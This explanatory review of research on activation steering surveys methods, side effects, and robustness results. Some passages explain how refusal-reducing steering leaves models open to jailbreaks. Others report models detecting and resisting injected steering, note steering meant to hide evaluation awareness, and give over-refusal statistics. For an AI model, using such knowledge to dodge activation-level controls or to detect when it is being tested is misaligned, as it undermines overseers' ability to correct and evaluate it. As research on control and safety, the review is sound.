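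The paper also cites a case where sparse autoencoders successfully stopped a model from using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, in its code. No other method in that comparison gave more control with less damage. Regular expressions are unusually distinctive, which may be why a single feature was enough to control them.

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and steering, and designing new ones only if those fail.

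### The cost of a refusal feature

O'Brien and colleagues chose their feature by testing its effect on refusals. They asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual on making Molotov cocktails and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped candidates to an activation of 12 and checked whether the model refused more of 250 other prompts. Several features increased refusals, and feature 22373 did so most strongly and consistently.

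The table shows how clamping this feature changed refusals on Wild Guard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and accuracy on two tests of general ability.

| Set-up | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
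| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Going from 10 to 12 raised the score on harmful prompts by about 5 points but lowered the score on harmless ones by 28. MMLU accuracy fell 23 points, to not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Over-refusal doesn't explain the lost accuracy, because the model never refused a benchmark question.

The system prompt barely affected general ability, but it increased needless refusals more than either clamp did. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process, these refusals rose from 21.6% to 55.2%.

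O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be more entangled with general ability than researchers had assumed. A simpler explanation for some of the damage may be the size of the change to the model's activations. A refusal feature is presumably inactive on most school mathematics problems, so clamping it to 12 adds 12 units of an irrelevant direction at every token. If the size of this change is the problem, adding a random vector of the same length should do about as much harm.

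Multiplying a feature's current value, instead of setting it to a fixed number, has no effect where the feature is inactive. A May 2026 experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread used this kind of steering, but choosing the right feature was still hard. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all looked related to blue, but one was more general. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which feature in each group would change the answer. Its guesses improved modestly when it had information about the later features that each candidate influenced.

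### Neurons as gated steering vectors

In November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic went back to neurons, which need no second network. A transformer's neurons sit in its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. In most current models, a neuron computes its activation by multiplying two readings of the residual stream $h$:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h) \times (u \cdot h)$$

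The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the stream. Its vectors $g$, $u$ and $w$ are fixed after training. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps very negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. When that factor is near zero, the neuron adds almost nothing, whatever the second reading is.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". It resembles the vectors that developers build, except that the model's own computation determines when it is added and how strongly. If the second reading is negative while the gate is open, the neuron adds $-w$ and pushes the opposite way. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that the signs of the two factors can combine in four ways, sometimes with different functions, so "turning up" a neuron can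 mean more than one thing.

Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what each neuron's output vector contributes to the model's answer. This approach accounts for both what triggers a neuron and what it does, unlike the labels in the earlier feature studies. They found that the output vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods.

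Matching trained methods would be a big improvement on the sparse autoencoder results, since neurons need neither training nor labelled examples. How big depends on which methods they matched, because the trained methods in *AxBench* ranged from nearly useless to nearly as good as prompting. The result also concerns only how well neurons steer, and they could still have just as many side effects as trained vectors.

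There is some reason to expect side effects. A developer who adds $w$ at every token removes the gate that made the neuron selective. The output vectors also overlap, since the 12,288 neurons in each layer of Qwen3-8B all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions.

*Neuron Persona Library* tested ungated pushes on Qwen3-8B, pushing each of its 442,368 neurons up and then down and asking the model "Who are you?" Each push started at 1.25 times the typical length of the activation and was reduced if the reply was incoherent. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. Another 4% were off topic. These pushes are far stronger than a careful developer would use, and the test used only one question, but the results show that a push along one neuron's vector can disturb even the model's account of what it is.

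A weaker push might not work at all. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, measures the strength of a push relative to the length of the activation divided by the length of the neuron's output vector. Call this relative strength $x$. If the two vectors start out perpendicular, the cosine between the new activation and the neuron's vector is

$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{1+x^2}}.$$

At $x = 0.5$ the cosine is 0.45, at $x = 1$ it is 0.71, and at $x = 2$ it is 0.89. Stronger pushes therefore align the activation more closely with the neuron's vector, and eventually the text collapses. Liu finds that a neuron can control a behaviour coherently only if the behaviour changes before the text collapses.

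A change in behaviour can also look more complete than it is. Changing a single neuron's activation could turn a refusal into fluent, on-topic text with no usable instructions. Of the six Llama neurons that Liu examined closely, only three led to usable content, and only in longer continuations.

### How readable neurons are

Shone and Dunlap's approach relies on neurons being fairly easy to interpret. The interpretability company Goodfire has made the strongest case that they are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. For example, one famous circuit in an image model seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata found that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination.

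Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles", meaning a neuron's positive or negative side, have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. Many neurons whose uses seem unrelated developed those uses from a single idea. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The exact percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the researcher includes.

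Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had one role or one dominant role, but some had several.

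In late November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined whether the sparsity result held in other models. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for each token. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. In the model that Goodfire had tested, the share rose from 7.8% to about 18% when inneratom-ai included an expert that handles every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

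### What a readable neuron is used for

The two Gemma trends have different implications for control. If a model needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is needed on the same share of tokens, or about one in five. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, the average neuron is needed on more than one in three. Changing a typical neuron should therefore affect a smaller share of what a larger model writes, which would help narrow control.

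The rising number makes it harder to find every neuron involved in a behaviour. This may be less of a problem for a single behaviour, because the figure of 286,000 covers everything the model does to predict a token, including grammar and spelling. Refusing a request might depend on very few of those neurons. But if it depends on thousands, changing one may achieve little, and changing all of them brings back the side effects the developer wanted to avoid.

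A neuron with readable output may still serve more than one task. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has a readable output, "John", which it adds both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who turned this neuron down to stop the model recommending the program might also make the model worse at questions about the Bible.

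A developer could use the gate to change the neuron only in the contexts that matter, but this requires some way of recognising those contexts. Choosing a different neuron might also work. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so turning down the "John" neuron might do little harm to either fact. That redundancy protects general ability but makes single neurons weaker as controls.

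A neuron's responses to related concepts are probably a more common problem than coincidences like this one. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone interpreting the network can reasonably treat these as one function, but someone using the neuron only to stop the model from discussing the *Titanic* would also affect how it handles steam engines.

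The size of a model may also affect how finely its neurons divide up a subject. When Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If the same is true of language models, larger ones should offer finer controls, but only for distinctions that were useful in training. Training is unlikely to produce, for example, a neuron that responds to questions about prop knives but not to questions about real ones.

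## Whether control holds on unfamiliar and hostile inputs

If no part of a model separates questions about prop knives from questions about real ones, a developer who wants fewer needless refusals has to change something the model uses for both. The change may look harmless on ordinary test questions and still weaken the model's safeguards elsewhere. Goyal and Daumé found this problem in all four chat models they tested, which had 2 to 8 billion parameters.

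### Fewer refusals, weaker safeguards

The two tasks were to reduce over-refusal and to make a model follow a text supplied with the question, even when the text contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, if the text says that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, the model should answer "Duke", although Arkansas won.

They compared five steering methods. Difference of means and ReFT-r1 work as described earlier. A linear probe uses the weights of a classifier trained to tell wanted examples from unwanted ones, and a supervised vector is trained directly to make the wanted answers likely. Partial orthogonalisation finds one direction for needless refusal and another for proper refusal, reduces their overlap, and removes what remains of the first from the activations. Each method used 256 training examples. In the constrained version of the over-refusal task,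 the examples of wanted behaviour included refusals of harmful requests, to make the vector less likely to suppress such refusals.

The table shows results for the constrained difference-of-means vector. The first column of results covers harmless questions that sound alarming, from a collection that the researchers hadn't used to build the vector. The other two columns show safety scores, where 1 means a classifier found no harmful replies. For the last column, the researchers combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks.

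| Model | Harmless questions answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.35 → 0.54 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell by 0.05 to 0.30 for all twenty combinations of model and constrained method. Safety on plain harmful requests changed much less, ranging from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.05. General ability mostly remained intact. The clear exception was the supervised vector on Qwen, which lowered MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33.

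The constraint did little to help. Goyal and Daumé ran four of the methods with and without it, and for three of them the average loss of safety under jailbreaks was 0.17 either way. For the supervised vector, the constraint cut the average loss from 0.23 to 0.12, but it also cut the average gain in the share of new harmless questions answered from 0.30 to about zero.

Steering towards the supplied text had a similar weakness. It raised the share of answers that followed the text by 0.08 to 0.27, and accuracy without any text changed by no more than 0.07. When the researchers supplied distracting texts, such as one about the 1996 championship for a question about 1994, accuracy fell in every case, by 0.10 to 0.25. For Qwen with the difference-of-means vector, it fell from 0.25 to 0.04. Steering presumably made the model rely more on any supplied text, whether or not it answered the question.

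### Why the first two tests miss the problem

Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along some refusal direction is above 5. Plain harmful requests score 10, and harmless questions that sound alarming score 6. A jailbreak makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one, so it also scores 6.

Steering then lowers every reading by 2. The harmless questions drop to 4, and the model answers them, as the developer wanted. Plain harmful requests drop to 8 and the model still refuses them, so the vector passes the test of control specificity. The vector also passes the test of general specificity, because arithmetic questions were never near the threshold. But the disguised requests also drop to 4, and the model complies with them. Adding plain harmful requests to the training examples doesn't reveal this failure, because those requests were never close to the threshold either.

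Goyal and Daumé found some evidence for this explanation when they plotted Qwen's activations at layer 20 along their two main axes of variation. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to the harmless questions than plain harmful requests did. The plot shows only two of 3,584 dimensions, though, so some other direction might separate the groups. A developer could tune the vector on known jailbreaks, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new ones.

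### Inputs that move the wrong way

Even on ordinary inputs, a steering vector that works on average can fail on individual questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested vectors for 40 behaviours on two chat models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). For each multiple-choice question, they measured how the model's preference for the answer showing the behaviour changed as they increased the steering strength. For several behaviours, the preference fell instead of rising on almost half of the questions.

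An average gain can easily hide declines on individual questions. If the preference rises by 2 on 60 questions and falls by 1 on the other 40, the average is still a gain of 0.8.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Although Tan and colleagues had shuffled the answer letters in the training examples, some vectors still worked better when the wanted answer was A and others when it was B.

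Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked on changed prompts, including some with instructions for or against the behaviour, though less well on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is awkward for developers, who mostly want to steer models towards behaviour they don't already show.

Results can also differ between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The methods were function vectors, task vectors and DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of a model's later and earlier layers. Earlier studies had reported success on a handful of models, but many of the 36 didn't improve and some got worse. The paper didn't test the standard difference-of-means method, so its results are mainly a reason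 not to assume that a method will work on a new model.

### Behaviours without a single direction

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun examined why some behaviours are harder to steer, using 36 behaviours and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. A difference-of-means vector is the average of the differences between paired examples. Braun found that steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions.

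Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, -1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, -3), the average is (1, 0) and each cosine is only 0.32, so the average describes neither pair well.

Steering was also more reliable when the vector's direction clearly separated examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite. Braun measured this separation as

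$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the readings for each group. If the means are 4 and 1 and both variances are 1, $d'$ is 3. With variances of 9, it is only 1 and the groups overlap heavily.

More data would probably not fix the unreliable vectors. For most behaviours, a vector built from 150 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with one built from 500. Braun also tried seven kinds of training prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, but they performed similarly overall and tended to do poorly on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture some behaviours. The evidence is correlational and comes from one old model, but both measures take little compute, and a developer can calculate them before steering.

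According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), some inputs steer the wrong way because the model's loss curves sharply in parts of activation space. The two explanations are compatible, since pushing activations in a straight line works poorly where the loss curves sharply.

### From multiple choice to free writing

Steering can have a reliable average effect even when its individual effects are unreliable. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) chose a layer and strength for seven behaviours in four chat models, then tested the same settings on new questions. The average gain in the probability of the target answer was 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on the new ones.

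Raj also required each setting to preserve accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. When accuracy was allowed to fall by up to 3 percentage points, 40 of 55 settings kept both the behaviour and the accuracy on new questions. When the limit was 1 point, only 9 of 24 did, though Raj notes that statistical uncertainty may explain some of these failures. Accuracy on GSM8K, which the settings were not required to preserve, fell by about 10 points on average under the 3-point limit. That test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

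Steering sycophancy had a weaker effect on unfamiliar subjects. Raj built steering vectors for sycophancy from questions about either politics or language technology and tested each vector on the other subject. Vectors that clearly worked on the subject they were built from typically kept a little under half of their effect on the other.

When the model wrote free-form answers, steering moved sycophancy in both directions as intended, from 2.29 down to 1.35 or up to 2.77 on a scale from 0 to 4. But hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered towards it or away from it, and steering towards refusal slightly lowered refusal, from 2.62 to 2.51. A judge model gave these scores and nobody checked them against human ratings, so the small differences may not mean much. Still, the scores are no evidence that the hallucination vectors, which Raj had selected on multiple-choice questions,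 reduce hallucination in free-form answers.

### Whether larger models are harder to steer

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, argues that steering may become less useful as models improve. If steering is too weak, the model recovers from it, and if it is too strong, the text becomes incoherent. The range between these limits could shrink until no useful strength remains. The author is especially concerned about safety tests in which developers steer a model away from suspecting that it is being tested, to see how it would behave in real use.

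In a small experiment, the author tried to make Gemma 3 models of different sizes say that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The smaller models gave this wrong answer at some strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent before they did. The trend was similar on two more questions in the three smallest models.

This is weak evidence. The vector came from a single pair of words, and the author measured lost ability with only five programming questions. The author also suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly. That would make it hard to steer these models towards a false fact, but it might not matter for other behaviours. One commenter tested a different steering method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit.

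Larger experiments give a mixed picture. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered refusals in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They summarised the largest effect in each model as

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models. The formula has three adjustable constants and only three models to fit, so it says little about other sizes. Ali and colleagues suggest that a larger model's extra computation "drowns out" the vector, but they left stronger vectors for later work.

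*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) varied the steering strength. Llama 70B reached the same peak effect as Llama 8B, and its text degraded less at high strengths, so a larger model may just need stronger steering.

### Whether models can detect steering

A model might also detect that someone has changed its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into them, added the vector for a concept, and asked whether they noticed anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They sometimes did so at the start of the reply, before the vector could have affected any text they had written. These were the most capable models in the study, but Lindsey found no simple trend across models.

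Whether a model detects an injection into its activations can depend heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied any injection, although its activations carried a clear signal of one. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the model wasn't just saying yes more often.

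Training can make detection much more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, used LoRA to train seven models to report injected concepts. The best one detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it hadn't seen in training and named 71.2% of them, without any false alarms. They treat detection as picking out a signal against the normal variation of activations:

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

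$\Sigma$ describes how activations vary without steering. A higher signal-to-noise ratio makes steering easier to detect. If $v$ has length 1 and points along a main axis where activations have a standard deviation of 2, steering at strength 4 gives a ratio of 2. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the ratio is 8. Strong steering in a direction where activations normally vary little should therefore be the easiest to detect.

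The trained models detected vectors that resembled those in their training but almost always missed vectors built by some other methods. For example, Gemma 2 9B detected 89% of difference-of-means vectors but only 1% of PCA vectors.

### Whether they can resist it

Learning to detect steering didn't help these models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often than before their detection training. Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. One reason is that very strong steering often made the original models incoherent, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

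The training had large side effects. Gemma's GSM8K accuracy fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%. Reducing Gemma's LoRA update to 90% of full strength preserved its detection ability but raised its GSM8K accuracy to only 33.2%.

Models can sometimes resist steering without special training. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking them to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them towards something unrelated. Llama-3.3-70B once began an answer about probability by describing body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered trials, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials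 without steering.

A steered model can restart an off-topic answer without detecting the vector, because it can read its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic opening to an unsteered Llama, it restarted more often than the steered one did. Steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no prior text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after Llama's own correction. The correction may have helped more just because it is better context than an ordinary passage, or because the model used some internal process to counteract the vector.

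A simple instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised the rate of recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. Such recovery could help against an attacker who tampers with activations, but could also interfere with a developer's safety steering. McKenzie and colleagues haven't tested recovery from steering towards behaviours such as honesty or harmful compliance. The models in all these experiments are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, so we can't infer from these results how often current models resist steering.

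### When steering makes a model more robust

Steering has one advantage over prompting when users are hostile. A user can tell a model to ignore its instructions, but text in the prompt cannot directly change the added vector, as *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) points out. That text can still change the activations that the vector is added to, which is how jailbreaks could get past the steered models in Goyal and Daumé's tests.

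The effect of steering on robustness to jailbreaks also depends on its direction. Goyal and Daumé made models more willing to comply, which is also what a jailbreak does. In the earlier example, a developer who raised the refusal reading by 2 would make disguised harmful requests less likely to succeed, but the model would also refuse more requests needlessly.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts telling them to conceal a mistake from a user or to dismiss someone in distress, then steered them towards honesty or compassion. Steering largely restored both behaviours. On MASK, an honesty benchmark, it raised Llama's score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. On a version of Llama that fine-tuning had made less honest, the same steering vector raised the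 score from 46.2% to 79.4%.

These results depended on the choice of layer, the training examples and how the researchers applied the vector. Adding it equally to every token lowered scores on all three tests of general ability and made long conversations more repetitive. Two other methods, which change only the tokens whose honesty or compassion reading falls below a threshold, mostly did less damage. One of them still reduced Llama's general ability under honesty steering, because many ordinary prompts fell near or below the threshold. The researchers used a fixed set of hostile prompts, so an attacker who adapted to the steering might succeed more often.

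The honesty vector may also have been too broad. Herbster and colleagues tested it in *Among Us*, a game in which impostors have to deceive the other players. Steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to as much as 95%. This is strong evidence that the vector works even when lying would help the model win. But this effect would be unwanted for a developer who wants the model to be honest with users and still able to play games or write convincing villains.

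## Limiting when, where and how far an intervention acts

If a developer wants a model to be honest with users but still able to bluff in a game, it might be enough to add an existing honesty vector only in conversations with users, rather than find a better one. Researchers have tried to reduce side effects by restricting when a vector is applied, which parts of the activation it depends on, and how far it can move the activation.

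### Steering only when a condition holds

The simplest restriction is to apply the intervention only to certain prompts. In CAST (Conditional Activation Steering), a developer builds a condition vector from contrasting examples, much as they would build a steering vector. The system measures the cosine between this vector and the model's activation on each prompt, and adds the steering vector, at full strength, only if the cosine is above a threshold.

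CAST fails when its check makes mistakes. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used CAST to make three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters refuse jailbreaks. All three then scored zero on two sets of maths problems, on which they had scored between 44% and 96% without steering. Sheng and colleagues think the check mistook maths problems for malicious requests. However, they were testing CAST as a rival to their own method, and the threshold may just have been badly set. In a different comparison, CAST barely changed Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU, which was 74.3% with CAST and 74.2% without steering.

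Still, the result shows why an average can be misleading for a method like this. Suppose steering lowers accuracy by ten points wherever it acts, and the check wrongly fires on 5% of harmless questions. The average loss is only half a point, but if that 5% includes nearly all the maths problems, people using the model for maths lose the full ten points on nearly every question.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the switch with a dimmer. Their method, DSAS, works with any steering method $T$ and changes each token's activation to

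$$h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h).$$

At each layer, a linear probe estimates the probability $g$ that the token belongs to the unwanted behaviour. For a plain steering vector, the formula reduces to $h + g\alpha v$. At a strength of $\alpha = 4$, a token rated 0.05 gets a push of 0.2 and one rated 0.9 gets a push of 3.6.

The probe needs little data. For toxic language, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained it on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence and kept only the five main axes of variation, because a probe with thousands of inputs trained on 64 examples could easily fit noise.

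They then compared how far each method could reduce toxic output while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table gives toxicity scores as percentages. CAA stands for Contrastive Activation Addition, and ITI pushes activations across the boundary found by a classifier.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
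| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |

DSAS improved both methods on every model. It didn't always beat CAST, which did better than ITI with DSAS on both Qwen models.

In a small demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, using refusals as examples of the wanted behaviour. Given the opening of a story about an old man in a forest, the model under ordinary CAA started writing about a "User" class in a computer program, whereas with DSAS it continued the story. A gate like DSAS controls when a vector acts but can't improve the vector. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the model steered by ITI with DSAS wrote about cheese, which avoids bananas but isn't the kind of refusal shown in the examples.

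DSAS also depends on a linear probe separating unwanted text from ordinary text. If the probe can't, its output stays near 0.5, and DSAS acts like ordinary steering applied to every token at about half strength. A confident mistake would be worse than this mild failure. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, jailbreaks gave harmful requests activations close to those of harmless ones, and a probe that reads the same activations could easily miss those requests.

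### Gates on single coordinates

Even when CAST or DSAS steers the right token, it adds the whole steering vector to the activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) argue in *GAPS* that this changes more than it needs to, because some coordinates of the activation carry no information about the behaviour and others may already have the value the developer wants. GAPS puts two gates on each coordinate.

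The fixed gate removes uninformative coordinates. For each one, the researchers estimate how often its value in a randomly chosen unwanted example exceeds its value in a randomly chosen wanted example. A coordinate with no information would give 50%. They keep it only if the figure differs from 50% by more than seven times

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{N_- + N_+ + 1}{12\,N_-\,N_+}},$$

the standard deviation one would expect from chance alone, where $N_-$ and $N_+$ are the numbers of unwanted and wanted examples. With 700 of each, the figure has to be below about 39% or above about 61%.

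The live gate runs at every token. It models a coordinate's values as one normal distribution in unwanted text and another in wanted text, and it allows the push only if the current value fits the unwanted distribution better. Suppose the unwanted mean is 2, the wanted mean is 0, and the spreads are equal. The gate then allows a push towards 0 for a coordinate at 1.4 but not for one at 0.4, which is already closer to the wanted mean.

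Fereidouni and colleagues tested the gates on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-3-1.7B, again limiting how much ability the models could lose. Without steering, 6.5% of Gemma's continuations were toxic. DSAS alone lowered this to 3.5%, and DSAS with GAPS to 0.5%. Adding GAPS to CAST cut the rate from 3.7% to 2.1% on Gemma and from 3.6% to 2.1% on Qwen.

Removing a concept such as "church" or "balloon" was much harder. On Gemma, the concept still appeared about 65% as often with CAST alone as it did without steering, and adding GAPS reduced this to 49%. On Qwen, adding GAPS reduced it from 67% to 61%.

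The researchers credit most of the improvement to the live gate. Their concept-removal results on Gemma support this, since the live gate alone reached 46% and the fixed gate alone made things slightly worse. But for toxicity on Gemma with CAST, the fixed gate alone did a little better, at 2.8% against 3.1% for the live gate alone. I would not conclude much from a gap that small. The main experiments also steered only one layer of two small models.

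Closing gates on some coordinates also changes the direction of the push. If the vector is (2, 1, 1) and the first gate is closed, the model receives (0, 1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the original. Which gates are open also varies from token to token. A developer who has measured the side effects of the full vector therefore can't assume that the gated version has the same side effects in a milder form.

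### Training the model to tolerate steering

Any gate will sometimes open by mistake, so it would help if steering did less damage when that happens. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) introduces KL-then-steer, a method that trains the model before anyone steers it in use. On harmless inputs, the training reduces the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's predictions with and without the steering vector. The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing, and about 0.12 if steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3.

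In experiments with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the vector still affected the model's responses to harmful inputs, so the model had not learned to ignore it on every input. Compared with the original model, the best version prevented 44% of jailbreak attacks and was almost as helpful on harmless requests.

KL-then-steer changes the model's weights, though, and avoiding that is one of the attractions of steering. The training also doesn't directly protect harmless inputs that are very different from the ones it used, which are probably where a gate is most likely to make mistakes.

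### Reading directions that ordinary inputs don't use

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues compared with CAST, has no separate check. It makes the push itself depend on the activation, so that the push is close to zero for ordinary inputs:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h, \qquad \Delta = \tilde\Delta P.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the steering strength and $\Delta$ is a matrix. The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space of a collection of ordinary activations, the directions in which none of them has any component. The developer then fits $\tilde\Delta$ by least squares so that malicious prompts produce a push close to the usual refusal vector $r$. Because the push is linear in the activation, it is algebraically equivalent to a weight change. AlphaEdit uses the same projection to protect a model when editing facts.

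Suppose activations have three coordinates and ordinary ones use only the first two, such as (3, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). $P$ then discards the first two coordinates and keeps the third. A malicious prompt has the activation (2, 1, 4), and the refusal vector is (0, 2, 0). A matrix that adds half of the third coordinate to the second changes the malicious activation to (2, 3, 4). Both ordinary activations stay unchanged at any steering strength because their third coordinate is zero.

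An ordinary user might ask something that isn't in the collection, with the activation (1, 2, 3). The matrix then adds 1.5 to the second coordinate, which is three quarters of the full refusal push, so the model may well refuse. The guarantee doesn't cover this activation, because it applies only to activations in the collection and others that lie in the same directions. The model may also fail to refuse a jailbreak, since one with the activation (2, 1, 0.4) gets a push of only 0.2.

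In a real model, the guarantee is only approximate, even for the collected activations. With enough prompts, ordinary activations use every direction at least slightly, so the true null space would contain few or no directions. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the least-used directions as if they were unused. If ordinary activations in the example had a third coordinate of 0.1 instead of 0, the intervention would push each one by 0.05, and doubling its strength would double the push.

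The results are still good. The table compares AlphaSteer with adding the refusal vector to every prompt. "Jailbreaks refused" is an average over seven kinds of attack, and the harmless questions all sound alarming.

| Model | Set-up | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless questions answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No steering | 48% | 92% | 81% |
| | Refusal vector | 100% | 4% | 65% |
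| | AlphaSteer | 92% | 91% | 84% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No steering | 21% | 97% | 96% |
| | Refusal vector | 100% | 72% | 1% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | No steering | 25% | 82% | 79% |
| | Refusal vector | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98% | 79% | 79% |

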